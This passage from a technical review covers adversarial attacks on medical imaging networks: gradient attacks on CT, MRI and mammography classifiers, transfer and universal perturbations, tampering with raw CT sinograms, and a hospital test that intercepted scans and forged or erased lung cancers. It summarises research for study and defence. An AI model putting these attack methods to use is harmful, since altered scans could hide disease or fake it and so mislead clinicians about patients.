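The CT network was probably no sturdier than the MRI network, although its accuracy under PGD was higher. If an attack reverses every answer, the network correctly classifies only the images it used to get wrong, so its accuracy becomes 100% minus the original figure. That would be 24.6% for CT, 23.6% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI, which is almost exactly what PGD produced. The attack therefore seems to have reversed nearly every answer from all three networks, and the CT network ended with a higher accuracy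 only because it had made more mistakes to begin with. PGD also seems to have worked against each network's own answer, whether or not that answer was correct. An attacker who knew the correct labels could leave the mistakes alone and push the accuracy close to zero.

On mammograms at ε = 0.004, single-step FGSM reduced accuracy nearly as much as PGD. On MRI, the network still classified 43% of images correctly under FGSM, but only 6.4% under PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the MRI network look far more robust than it was.

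Joel and colleagues measured the smallest change that would reverse the network's answer for each image. For the most sensitive fifth of the images, PGD succeeded with an ε below 0.0003 on CT, 0.00025 on mammograms and 0.0006 on MRI. The networks were also wrong more often on these images than on the rest when the images were unaltered. Excluding them raised the accuracy on unaltered CT images from 75.4% to 81.3%, which implies that the network was right on only about 52% of the sensitive fifth. It was close to guessing on these images, so a tiny change was enough to reverse its answer. Joel and colleagues suggest sending such images to a radiologist instead of relying on the network, which would make sense even without the risk of an attack.

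Joel and colleagues ran the same attacks on classifiers for two standard non-medical benchmarks. At ε = 0.004, PGD lowered the accuracy of a classifier of everyday photographs from 86.1% to 71.9% but had almost no effect on a classifier of handwritten digits. They conclude that medical networks are more vulnerable than others and suggest two possible reasons: medical scans look much alike, and the networks are too large for the task.

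The datasets differ in too many ways for the comparison to support a general rule. The CT and MRI images were 224 pixels a side and the photographs were 32, so the attack could change 49 times as many pixels in each medical image. The photograph collection was also over 20 times the size of the CT set. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites the results at ε = 0.004 as a sign that medical networks rely on fine patterns that clinicians cannot see. The Yale experiments didn't test that claim, though it may be true.

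### Adversarial training and its cost

The most direct defence is to include attacked images in the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM. Joel and colleagues used PGD, and made up every training batch of half normal images and half newly attacked images with their correct labels. They had to compute new attacks for every batch because the network keeps changing during training.

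At ε = 0.002, this raised the accuracy under PGD from 26.9% to 67.7% for CT, from 27.7% to 63.4% for mammography and from 24.3% to 87.2% for MRI. The abstract gives these figures right after those for a stronger attack (ε = 0.004), so the two are easy to confuse. All three networks remained less accurate under attack than on unaltered images.

The 67.7% accuracy may overstate the real protection. If this attack also tried to change the network's own answers, it would have turned some wrong answers into right ones. If the trained CT network was still right on 75% of unaltered images and the attack reversed right and wrong answers equally often, an accuracy of 67.7% would mean that about 15% of all answers had changed.

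The maximum perturbation size used in training also limits the protection. Joel and colleagues trained with an ε of 0.003 for CT, 0.002 for mammography and 0.004 for MRI, so the test at 0.002 was no stronger than the attacks in training. Accuracy dropped again when they tested with larger perturbations. When they raised the training ε beyond a certain size, the network stopped learning and did badly on both normal and attacked images.

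Training also takes longer. Each attack during training took up to seven gradient calculations per image, and half of every batch was attacked, so the total was about 4.5 times the computation of ordinary training. This is manageable for a few thousand nodules but a serious burden for 870,000 brain CT slices.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered scans may matter more to a hospital, because nearly all its scans will be unaltered. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020) measured this loss on three collections in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. Adversarial training significantly lowered the AUC on unaltered images in two small collections, of 888 chest CT scans and 917 knee MRI scans. The loss was smaller in a collection of 191,027 chest X-rays.

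Han and colleagues then removed it by changing the network. Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales internal signals by their average and spread over a batch of images. Attacked images have different averages from normal ones, and mixing the two seems to impair the network's performance. The researchers therefore used separate normalization layers for normal and attacked images, with all other parameters shared. On normal images from each of the three collections, this network's performance did not differ significantly from that of a network with ordinary training.

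According to Han and colleagues, the accuracy on normal images comes from one set of layers and the robustness from the other. In clinical use, a hospital would have to choose a set for each scan without knowing whether anyone had altered it. If it always used the layers for normal images, it would keep the accuracy but might lose much of the robustness.

Adversarial training also improved maps of the pixels that most affected each network's answer. Six radiologists rated how well the maps pointed to the disease, from 0 for useless to 5 for clear and unambiguous. On chest CT, the average rating was 0.47 for ordinary training, 2.32 for adversarial training and 2.50 with the two sets of layers. This fits the idea that ordinary networks rely partly on faint patterns outside the lesion and that adversarial training makes those patterns less useful. Adversarial training could be valuable for hemorrhage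 detection, where doctors judged more than a quarter of the heat maps from the Burduja system to be wrong.

### The random-noise control

The Yale results alone don't rule out that the networks would have failed after any change of that size. *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, from November 2026, tests this on brain MRI. Its network distinguishes gliomas, tumours that grow within the brain tissue, from meningiomas, which grow from the membranes around it. The network processes the whole head in three dimensions, using four types of MRI image per patient. It classified 96% of 450 test patients correctly.

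The researchers attacked the model with FGSM at three strengths. As a control, they changed every value by the same amount as FGSM did, but chose the direction at random.

| ε | Answers reversed by FGSM | Gliomas | Meningiomas | Answers reversed by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.9% | 5.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 56.7% | 33.9% | 83.4% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 74.3% | 53.7% | 98.5% | 0% |

Judging by the study's counts, these percentages refer to 420 patients whom the network had classified correctly with more than 90% confidence, so high confidence gave little protection. At the highest strength, the network still correctly classified only three of the 193 meningiomas in this group.

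These ε values are on a different scale from a CT window because the researchers subtracted each image's mean and divided by its standard deviation before the attack. An ε of 0.01 is therefore 1% of a standard deviation. If the pixel values of a brain CT slice in the brain window have a standard deviation of 0.3161, as in the Burduja data, the three strengths correspond to 0.25, 0.76 and 1.3 HU. This conversion is only a rough guide to size because MRI has no fixed unit to convert from.

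The control shows that the direction of the change did the damage, not its size. The linear picture also predicts this result. The network's input consists of about 8.4 million numbers, so random changes would move a linear model's score about 2,900 times less than FGSM does. The researchers also conclude that the network is stable under realistic variation, but this test cannot show that. A different scanner or a moving patient changes an image systematically, and even real low-dose CT noise changed some of the answers in the experiment by Peng and colleagues.

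The gap between the two tumour types could also matter for triage, because an average flip rate hides whether an attack mainly causes missed lesions or false alarms, which have very different consequences. The researchers' heat maps suggest an explanation for the gap. The network relied mostly on the tumour itself for gliomas, but for meningiomas it relied on a wide area around the tumour and along the skull, which gave an attack more pixels through which to change the prediction.

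Another possible explanation is that the glioma and meningioma scans came from separate collections. Even healthy tissue differed in brightness between the two groups by up to 1.15 standard deviations. The network may have learned some of that difference, and the attack may have exploited it.

### Attackers without access to the model

All the attacks described so far used the gradient of the network under attack. An outsider would usually have to compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers to the target. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, studied what this transfer depends on. They used 88,702 photographs of the retina, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 microscope images of lymph nodes, but no CT scans. Their attacker could not submit images to the target network to see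 how it responded.

They set ε to 0.02 for pixel values between −1 and 1, which is equivalent to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 HU in the brain window. They chose this value as the largest change that still looked subtle on all three kinds of image. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over FGSM and PGD and over two network designs. Pretraining means both networks were first trained on everyday photographs.

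| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Target without pretraining, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| No pretraining, same design, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| No pretraining, same design, different data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
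| No pretraining, different designs, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| No pretraining, different designs and data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Shared pretraining made the attack on retinal photographs much stronger. The AUC of 0.00 means that the attacked network ranked essentially every healthy eye as more diseased than every diseased one, although the attacker never had access to the network. Without pretraining, the same attack left an AUC of 0.44. Bortsova and colleagues think that pretrained networks keep some of what they learned from the pretraining photographs, so their decision boundaries lie closer together and a change that crosses one is likely to cross the other. In support of this, pretraining helped transfer most where it also improved accuracy most. On the lymph node images, it didn't improve accuracy and made transfer weaker.

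The attack was also weaker when the attacker's substitute and the target network were trained on different data. In these experiments, the two training sets were halves of the same collection, with the same kinds of patients and cameras. A network that a company trained on its own hospitals' scans would differ more from an attacker's substitute, so transfer to its product could well be weaker than in the table. The attacks did almost nothing to networks trained on a small private set without pretraining. On retinal photographs, the AUC of such a network fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but the network was already poor before the attack. With pretraining, the AUC on unaltered images was 0.88, and an attack from a similarly pretrained substitute lowered it to 0.13.

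Bortsova and colleagues therefore advise developers to avoid standard designs, pretraining and public data where they can, and not to publish details of how they built a system. This would make a substitute model harder to build, but it can reduce accuracy, and secrecy does not protect against an insider who has the model. They present this approach only as an addition to other defences.

As a stricter control than random noise, they also shuffled the computed perturbation's values among the pixels, which kept the overall size of the change the same. At ε = 0.02, the shuffled version barely affected the AUC on any of the three kinds of image. On retinal photographs at ε = 0.06, however, shuffled FGSM noise lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.73, so part of the damage at that strength comes from degrading the image.

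*Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* tests whether adversarial perturbations made for one network also mislead others that classify three types of tumour on MRI. The main designs were ResNet, which has shortcuts between layers; a dilated ResNet, whose filters skip pixels to cover a wider area; and ResNeXt, which processes each image along many parallel paths. The ResNet had the lowest accuracy under a transferred attack, 58.4%, when tested with a PGD perturbation from a dilated ResNet at ε = 0.03. The dilated network fell to 60.0% under FGSM at ε = 0.05. Both networks were more than 90% accurate on unaltered images.

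Perturbations transferred much less well between the ResNeXt and the other designs. The largest ResNeXt stayed above 87% accuracy against FGSM perturbations from other networks at ε = 0.03. The ResNet and the dilated ResNet stayed above 88% accuracy against PGD perturbations from ResNeXt networks. So an attacker would do best with a substitute that resembles the target, and an attack that fails when generated on one substitute might succeed when generated on another.

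The ResNet and the dilated ResNet were most vulnerable to attack when the researchers shrank the images from 512 to 160 pixels a side and left out the usual random flips and rotations in training. Their accuracy on unaltered images stayed high, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The smaller images had about a tenth as many pixels, so the result also counts against the idea that more pixels always make a network easier to attack.

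Transferred attacks are inefficient. The Yale team reversed almost every classification with an ε of 0.004, while the transferred attacks on MRI classifiers used an ε of 0.03 to 0.05 and still left more than half of the classifications correct. That larger ε would correspond to 2.4 to 4 HU in the brain window. Bortsova and colleagues also found that transferred perturbations became visible before they reached their full effect, and they doubt that medical networks are especially easy to attack from outside.

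### One pattern for many scans

The attacks described so far need a separate perturbation for each scan. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the classifier's answer on most images it is added to. An attacker can compute it in advance and then needs only a program that adds it to each new scan.

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, built such patterns for photographs of skin lesions, cross-sectional scans of the retina and chest X-rays. They start with an empty pattern, pick a training image at random and use FGSM to find a small change that pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer on that image. They add the change to the pattern, scale the pattern back if it exceeds a size limit, and repeat with further images. Changes that work on many images accumulate, while those that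 work on only one tend to cancel out.

On chest X-rays, adding the same pattern to every image reversed 79.8% of the answers from one network. The pattern changed each pixel by at most about 10 of 256 grey levels, and a random pattern of similar size reversed 3.0%. Ten grey levels would be about 3.2 HU in the brain window, ten times the 0.32 HU that corresponds to an ε of 0.004. The change is larger because a single pattern has to work on every image.

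Hirano and colleagues also made patterns that push every image towards a chosen answer. One of these made the network classify 92% of pneumonia X-rays as normal while it still classified all the normal ones correctly. This would be the more dangerous version for a triage tool, because the software would miss most disease without raising unusual alarms.

Patterns computed on one network transferred poorly to other designs, changing only about 10% of their answers on chest X-rays and 2% on retinal scans. On skin photographs, they changed about 45%. An attacker with only a substitute network might therefore have little success with a universal pattern on grey-scale images.

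Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, did not need a substitute network. They added a random smooth wave to the adversarial pattern, submitted a set of images to the target network and kept the wave if the network's total confidence in its original answers fell. If it did not fall, they tried subtracting the wave instead. After up to 5,000 rounds, most of the resulting patterns had success rates between 40% and 90%, though a few did no better than random patterns. Because the waves vary slowly across the image, shrinking a slice would hardly weaken them.

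This method requires many evaluations of the target network. Koga and Takemoto used 200 chest X-ray images, so 5,000 rounds with two attempts each could take 2 million evaluations. At one scan a minute, that would last nearly four years. The method also needs the network's confidence score, and a hospital product may show only whether it raised an alert. The attack is realistic if the attacker has a private copy of the software that returns scores, but hardly realistic through a hospital's normal workflow.

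Adversarial training gave mixed results here. Hirano and colleagues retrained their networks on images with universal patterns, then computed a new pattern against each retrained network. After five rounds, the share of reversed answers fell from 70.2% to 13.1% on retinal scans, but only from 92.2% to 82.1% on skin photographs. On chest X-rays, it fell from 81.7% to 46.7% because the network now classified healthy patients correctly. The attacked network still classified 92% of the pneumonia cases as normal.

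### From these scans to brain CT

The numerical bounds do not carry over to brain CT. Joel and colleagues report that their pixel values had a variance of 1 and that the attack kept them between 0 and 1. Both cannot be true, so nobody can convert their ε to HU with confidence. If the scale from 0 to 1 covered a typical lung window of 1,500 HU, an ε of 0.004 would allow a change of 6 HU. That is trivial for a lung nodule, which differs from the air-filled tissue around it by hundreds of HU, but it exceeds the contrast between normal brain tissue and a stroke three hours after onset.

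The tasks also differ, because the Yale networks classified lesions that experts or software had already located, while a hemorrhage network has to search about 35 slices of a whole head. This gives an attacker more pixels to change, but if only one slice is altered, its neighbours may help the network to compensate. The hemorrhage networks were trained on far more scans than the Yale networks and are more accurate than the lung network. But accuracy alone does not protect a network, since the Yale MRI network classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and PGD still reversed essentially all its answers.

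A brain CT attack is harder if the altered image has to be stored as a CT file, because the change must then survive rounding to whole HU. None of these experiments required that, and Bortsova and colleagues state that their attacker feeds images straight into the network. But the HU scale is the same everywhere and radiologists use standard windows, so an attacker can copy the likely preprocessing of a CT product more easily than that of an MRI product, where every developer has to choose how to standardise brightness.

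The findings on transfer should apply to brain CT, at least in direction, because they depend more on how developers build networks than on the type of scan. A hemorrhage detector built from a public pretrained network and the RSNA scans, like the Burduja system, would be the most vulnerable because an attacker can obtain both. A commercial product with private training data and its own design should be harder to attack from outside, but how much harder is unknown.

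Adversarial training should suit hemorrhage better than early stroke. Fresh blood is about 15 HU brighter than grey matter, so a network can learn to ignore changes of 1 HU and still have plenty of contrast. A three-hour-old stroke is only 4.3 HU darker than healthy tissue, and a perturbation that brightens the lesion by 2.15 HU and darkens the healthy tissue by the same amount removes that contrast. Training with a bound of 0.027 or more in the brain window allows this perturbation, so some training images labelled as strokes would no longer show one, and the network would have to learn to report strokes that are not visible.

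## Attacks on faint-object detection and raw data in CT

A stroke detector must detect a faint patch in a noisy image and, ideally, show where it is. In June 2026, researchers in Italy attacked a network that does this on CT scans of a test object. Other researchers have altered the scanner's measurements before software turns them into an image, which lets an attacker avoid some of the obstacles posed by stored CT files.

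### Faint discs in a block of plastic

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* uses an acrylic test object, or phantom, containing ten cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide. The cylinders hold a dilute iodine solution that is 45 or 55 HU brighter than the acrylic. Valeri, Bartolucci and colleagues described the images and the network in 2023 in *UNet and MobileNet CNN-based model observers for CT protocol optimization*. Of the 30,000 images, each covering a 5 cm square, 20,000 contain one cylinder and 10,000 contain none. Thirty radiologists and medical physicists each rated 1,000 images from 0 (surely absent) to 3 (surely present) and marked the centre of anything they saw.

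The network learned to reproduce these human answers, right or wrong. It is meant to replace people in judging how far a hospital can lower the radiation dose before faint objects become hard to see.

The cylinders differ from their background by far more HU than a stroke does, but the images are also noisier. For 4 mm cylinders at 45 HU, the contrast was 1.9 to 3.1 times the noise, depending on the dose. With the 3.4 HU of noise that Okimoto and colleagues measured in head scans, this ratio is about 1.3 for a three-hour stroke and about 4.4 for fresh blood, so the phantom falls between the two. The phantom is less like a head scan in object size and background. A stroke 3 cm across covers over 50 times the area of a 4 mm disc, which makes it easier to find than a smaller object with the same ratio, but the brain's folds and fluid spaces, which the acrylic lacks, make detection harder.

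The network is a U-Net, a design that condenses an image into a compact summary and then expands it back to full size. Extra connections carry fine detail directly from the condensing half to the expanding half. The network computes a confidence score between 0 and 1 from the summary, and the program converts this score to the scale from 0 to 3. The expanding half produces a heat map whose peak is the predicted position.

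The researchers had full access to the network and attacked its two outputs separately. FGSM perturbations with ε between roughly 0.002 and 0.05, which the researchers describe as invisible, changed the confidence rating on up to about 75% of images. FGSM also changed the predicted position on about 25% of images with small perturbations and 42% with moderate ones.

These ε values apply to normalized images, so they have no exact equivalent in HU. If the program rescaled each image's own range to 0–1, that range would be something like 150 to 250 HU, including both noise and contrast. An ε of 0.05 would then allow a change of about 10 HU, roughly half the noise in a single pixel. The same fraction of the noise in a head scan would be less than 2 HU.

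The 75% success rate counts any change in the network's rating, whether from "likely present" to "surely present" or to "surely absent", so it is not the share of objects that the network missed. If the program rounds the score to the nearest of four evenly spaced values, every score is within 0.17 of a cut-off. A hemorrhage detector with a single threshold at 0.5 can produce scores much further from its cut-off, so the 75% probably overstates how often such an attack would cancel an alert.

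The other attack comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Instead of taking one step of fixed size, it searches for the smallest perturbation η that changes the answer, by minimizing

‖η‖² + c × g(x + η)

The first term is the overall size of the change. The function g is positive while the network's original answer still scores highest and falls to zero or below once another answer overtakes it, and c sets the weight of g relative to the first term. This search succeeded on 52% of images for classification and 55% for localization, and its changes were less visible than those FGSM needed.

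The 52% success rate is suspiciously low. FGSM had already shown that a misleading change exists for about 75% of images, and the formula penalizes large changes but does not forbid them, so a complete search should have done at least as well. The optimizer must have missed many perturbations, perhaps because the attack needed class scores that the researchers had to build artificially from the network's single output.

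### Why the position was harder to disturb

The researchers suggest that the U-Net's built-in sense of position protects localization. The scoring rule probably helps too. Valeri and colleagues count a predicted centre as correct if it is within 2.3 to 3.5 mm of the true centre, depending on the size of the cylinder. That distance is always at least the cylinder's radius, so a successful attack has to push the predicted centre to the edge of the object or beyond. This usually means weakening the peak in the heat map and building up another elsewhere, whereas a slight shift in a single number changes the confidence rating.

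A single FGSM step is poorly suited to moving a peak because the best direction changes as the peak moves. The optimization-based attack recomputes its direction many times, and it disrupted localization about as well as classification. Localization is therefore harder to disrupt than classification with one step, but not obviously harder with many.

A correct position in the heat map would help triage only if the software used it. An alert normally depends on the score, so an attacker who lowers the score can ignore the heat map. Software could compare the two outputs and flag a scan with a sharp peak but a low score, although an attacker who knew this could attack both outputs together. The phantom study did not try this.

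### What adversarial training changed

The researchers then applied adversarial training. In their earlier trials, training on attacked images prepared in advance had not helped, so they computed new ones throughout training, as the Yale team had.

FGSM now almost never changed the rating with ε up to about 0.01, but larger perturbations still did, on about 60% of images at ε = 0.1. The optimization-based attack's success rate on classification fell from 52% to 7%, or to 13% when the team also trained against attacks on position. That search had missed many perturbations on the original network, so the 7% probably understates the share of images that remain vulnerable.

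Training against attacks on the rating also made the position harder to disturb, presumably because both outputs share the first half of the network. The training made no significant difference to accuracy on unaltered images at any dose. The researchers measured accuracy as the area under a curve that credits a detection only if the position is also right. Han and colleagues had found a loss of accuracy on small collections of scans, but the phantom task is simpler, uses far more images, and has objects with much more contrast than an early stroke.

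### From measurements to an image

A CT scanner doesn't record pixels. It sends X-ray beams through the body from many angles and measures how much each beam weakens on the way. The table of these measurements is called a sinogram. In symbols,

f = Au + n

where u is the image, A is the calculation that adds up attenuation along each beam, f is the sinogram and n is noise. Reconstruction means working back from f to u.

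Filtered back projection, the classic method, sharpens the measurements and spreads each one back along its beam. Total variation methods search for an image that fits the measurements without too many abrupt changes in brightness. Newer methods use neural networks, either to clean up a finished reconstruction or to do part of the calculation. When the dose is low or there are few viewing angles, quite different images can fit the same measurements almost equally well, and the reconstruction method determines which one is produced.

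Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery*, added perturbations to simulated sinograms of human chests. They tested six reconstruction methods with full knowledge of each. They designed one attack to degrade the whole image and another to change the appearance of one lung nodule without altering its surroundings. For the second attack, they used a mask to confine the perturbation to beams passing through the region around the nodule, and a classifier that separates benign from malignant nodules to determine the perturbation's direction.

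Gandikota and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier so that the attack had to visibly change the nodule. An attack on an ordinary classifier would have changed the output without any visible change in the nodule, as happened with the Yale classifiers.

The table shows image quality in decibels when no measurement changed by more than 1% of the sinogram's range. A 10-decibel drop means the typical pixel error is about three times as large.

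| Reconstruction method | Whole image, no attack | Whole image, general attack | Nodule, no attack | Nodule, localized attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered back projection | 30.4 | 25.2 | 31.5 | 22.3 |
| Total variation | 31.6 | 25.2 | 31.8 | 22.7 |
| Back projection, then U-Net | 35.5 | 18.4 | 35.7 | 19.4 |
| iRadonMap (learned back projection) | 33.9 | 18.0 | 34.1 | 18.9 |
| Learned gradient descent | 34.6 | 21.1 | 34.9 | 22.0 |
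| Learned primal-dual | 35.7 | 9.5 | 36.0 | 18.3 |

The general attack hurt the neural methods more than the classical ones. Learned primal-dual, which alternates between neural layers and the physics of the scan, gave the best images without an attack but by far the worst under attack. However, a ruined image is easy to notice, so a hospital would repeat the scan.

The localized attack is more worrying. It changed the classifier's output for every nodule, with all six reconstruction methods. The typical change in the sinogram was about 0.2% of its range, and the image barely changed outside the area around the nodule, except with learned primal-dual. The same classifier was used to guide the attack and to measure its success, so it is unknown how many radiologists would have changed their minds.

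Filtered back projection is linear, which helps explain why the attack succeeds against it. The image reconstructed from the sum of two sinograms is the sum of their separate images, so an attacker who adds the measurements a lesion would have produced makes that lesion appear in the scan. Any reconstruction method immune to this would also miss real lesions.

The same reasoning gives a rough figure for the brain. A three-hour-old stroke 3 cm across weakens a beam less than healthy tissue would, and the difference is equivalent to about 0.13 mm of water. The beam's full path through the head is equivalent to at least 170 mm of water, so hiding the stroke would take a change of less than 0.1% in the measurements from beams that cross it. Nobody has tried this on head scans. The simulated chest scans also used low doses, which left more room for alternative images than an ordinary head CT would.

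### Checks on the finished image

When an attacker alters the measurements, the scanner's own software still produces the image, so the image has the usual noise texture and the file has no history of editing. A check that starts with the finished image has no earlier version to compare it with.

Comparing an altered image with the original measurements may not expose the change. Gandikota and colleagues calculated the sinogram each altered image would produce and compared it with the unaltered sinogram. With filtered back projection, the agreement was 33.79 decibels, against 33.81 for the unaltered image. With the other reconstruction methods, agreement fell by at most about 0.2 decibels. Comparing the sinogram with a trusted copy would reveal the alteration, but the copy has to be made before the attacker gets to the data.

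Rounding to whole HU gives little protection against changes to the raw data, although it can erase a small change to a stored file. Reconstructed pixels have fractional values before rounding, so the average effect of the change survives.

The attack is hard to carry out because the attacker has to reach the scanner or its reconstruction computer in the short time between the measurement and the image, and has to know the reconstruction method in use. Gandikota and colleagues found that the attacker does not always need to know the method, since perturbations computed for filtered back projection, whose formula is public, also badly damaged the images from all the neural methods. They tested this only for the general attack, and targeting one lesion without knowing the method may be harder.

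Later attacks have mostly been on MRI. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) made tiny changes to raw brain and knee data so that two neural reconstruction methods would draw a short white line absent from the original. Three standard measures of image quality could not reliably detect the false images. Their scores for reliable and false reconstructions overlapped almost completely, since one small line hardly affects an average over the whole picture. A line is far from a convincing lesion, but they suggest inserting real disease from other patients' scans as a next step.

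Generative methods are also vulnerable. *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (2024) tested a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise. A perturbation computed on a different network distorted the grey matter in the diffusion model's reconstruction.

Researchers still disagree about whether classical methods are safer than neural ones. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) finds no conclusive evidence that neural methods are more sensitive to worst-case changes, and Buğday and colleagues describe the published results as contradictory. Part of the disagreement arises because studies try to change different things. In the chest experiments, classical methods preserved the whole image clearly better than neural methods did, but protected a single nodule no better. *Robustness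 and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (2024) gives another reason. Some experiments use one fixed measurement process, while others vary it or leave it unknown to the method, and these other experiments can produce drastic errors that do not fit the measurements.

### Errors from ordinary scanner noise

Noise can also make a network give a wrong answer, even when nobody has tampered with the scan. In the phantom scans of Peng and colleagues, noise at the lowest dose setting changed the body part the network named on 18% of brain and neck scans. The figure was about 1% at a setting their clinic commonly uses, which has eight times the dose and about a third of the noise, and 88.6% in simulations at half the lowest dose setting.

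Their main network was more easily fooled than average. Across the 100 networks they trained the same way, the rate at the lowest dose averaged 5.2% for brain and neck scans. They easily repaired the fault by retraining the network on data that included simulated noisy images that had fooled it. After one round, noise no longer changed any answers on the brain and neck scans, and after two rounds it changed none on any of the scans.

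Lung nodule detectors have often performed well on noisy scans. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one publicly available detector stayed nearly as accurate at simulated lower doses, but did worse on 5 mm slices, because thick slices blend a small nodule with the tissue above and below it. The paper attributes the detector's stability at lower doses to random noise leaving the average brightness unchanged. This explanation is incomplete, because the noise that misled Peng's network also leaves the average brightness unchanged. *Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung nodule detection system* also reports stable detection across doses in phantom tests, and attributes it to a large and varied training set.

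The closest evidence for brain CT concerns missing data rather than noise. *Improving Automated Hemorrhage Detection in Sparse-view Computed Tomography* (2023) examined head scans made from fewer angles than usual, which leaves streaks in the image. Removing the streaks with a neural network significantly improved automated hemorrhage detection, so a detector's accuracy can depend on steps that come before detection.

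Peng and colleagues argue that noise is the more relevant test for medicine, because a specially computed perturbation is unlikely to occur by chance. They are right that it is unlikely, since ordinary noise in the linear hemorrhage example would have to reach about 20 standard deviations to cancel the alert. But an attacker would compute the perturbation deliberately, so its rarity in normal scans doesn't indicate how often an attack would work.

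A CT reconstruction method can handle noise well and still be vulnerable to attack. *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026) found that learned primal-dual held up well under added noise because it uses the measurements repeatedly instead of cleaning up a fixed image. Gandikota and colleagues found that the same type of method was the most fragile of six under attack. A hospital that chose its reconstruction software by noise tests alone could end up with the one that is easiest to attack.

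However, training against attacks can help with noise. In *No Surprises* (2020), strong simulated CT noise lowered a lung nodule network's score from 0.86 to 0.78. Scores fell less for networks trained on PGD perturbations, while training on the simulated noise made little difference. Peng's retraining probably worked better because it used only the noise patterns that had fooled the network.

Errors from noise and errors from attacks also need different remedies. A hospital can estimate its error rate from noise by scanning a phantom repeatedly, and can often correct a doubtful result with a second scan, because the noise will be different. The software makes the same error every time it reads an altered file, and a second scan would expose the alteration only if the attacker could not alter that scan too.

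## The hospital test in which CT scans were intercepted and altered

Researchers ran all the attacks described so far on their own computers, using images or measurements they already had. A real attacker would first have to reach the scans. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team from Ben-Gurion University and Soroka University Medical Center in Israel gained access to scans in a working hospital. In another experiment, the team added fake lung cancers to chest CT scans or removed real ones, and radiologists rarely noticed. These forgeries changed the visible anatomy, so they were not imperceptible perturbations, and none of the CT scans showed a brain.

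### Inside the hospital network

With the hospital's permission, the team hid a small computer on the connection between the CT scanner's workstation and the network that leads to the PACS, the hospital's image store. Installing it took 30 seconds. They then scanned a medical dummy and examined the data that passed through the device.

The scanner sent two copies of each scan, one unencrypted to an internal web viewer and the other to the PACS over TLS. TLS normally encrypts data in transit, but the contents of this copy were readable too. Within ten minutes, the device had also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

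Mirsky and colleagues state that they both intercepted and manipulated scans in the hospital, but they describe only the interception in detail. The difference matters because replacing a scan is harder than reading it. They also don't explain why the PACS copy was readable. Some versions of TLS can leave the contents readable and still detect any change to them. If the hospital's system worked that way, the device could have read the PACS copy but not altered it without being detected. The copy sent to the web viewer had no such protection.

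The hospital was probably not unusual for its time. Its PACS supplier, with over 2,000 installations worldwide, told the team that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because encryption was not common practice. Many hospitals also had old scanners and databases that could not handle encryption. Mirsky says in Security Magazine's *Researchers Show How Hackers Can Dupe Radiologists and A.I. Software* (2019) that hospitals also didn't encrypt because they assumed an internal network with no internet connection was safe. An intruder could still get in through the Wi-Fi or by walking into the building, and hospitals were starting to connect these networks to the internet.

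### Forging and erasing lung cancers

The forgeries came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One generates images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, which makes the first network's images more realistic as training continues.

The program alters scans without any manual editing. It picks a spot in the lung, cuts out a small cube of the scan around it and blanks the centre, which the network then fills to match the surrounding tissue. One version of the network learned from 169 real nodules between 10 and 16 mm wide, so it adds a large nodule. Another produces tissue that looks healthy because it learned from tiny benign nodules. Resizing blurs the new patch, so the program adds noise to match the rest of the scan before pasting the patch back.

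Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 chest scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with some of them. Thirty had forged cancers, 30 had erased cancers, ten had real cancers and ten were healthy. The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each type. The team also tested the software that won a million-dollar competition for lung cancer detection in 2017.

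| Readers | Forged cancer accepted as real | Patient with erased cancer judged healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, before the warning | 99% | 94% |
| Radiologists, after the warning | 60% | 87% |
| Overall rate, before the warning | 99.2% | 95.8% |
| Overall rate, after the warning | 70% | 90% |

Mirsky and colleagues give both sets of figures without explaining the difference, but the overall rates appear to include the software. After the warning, the three radiologists made 15 judgments on forged cancers and accepted nine (60%) as real. If the software accepted all five forgeries, the total would be 14 out of 20, or 70%, matching the overall rate. The other figures fit in the same way. Since a warning has no effect on software, the radiologists' own figures are the better measure of how much the warning helped.

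In another discrepancy, the text describes the software as completely fooled, which fits the 95.8%, but the detailed counts show that it missed only 26 of the 30 patients with erased cancers. By the same counts, the radiologists missed 81 of 90, which is 90% instead of 94%. If the counts are right, the warning hardly helped with erased cancers.

On the unaltered scans in the first round, the radiologists were right in 59 of 60 readings, so the tampering caused nearly all of their errors. After the warning, they correctly identified only two erased nodules and reported five erasures that had never happened. They did better with forged cancers, partly because one of them noticed a pattern that exposed several of the forgeries.

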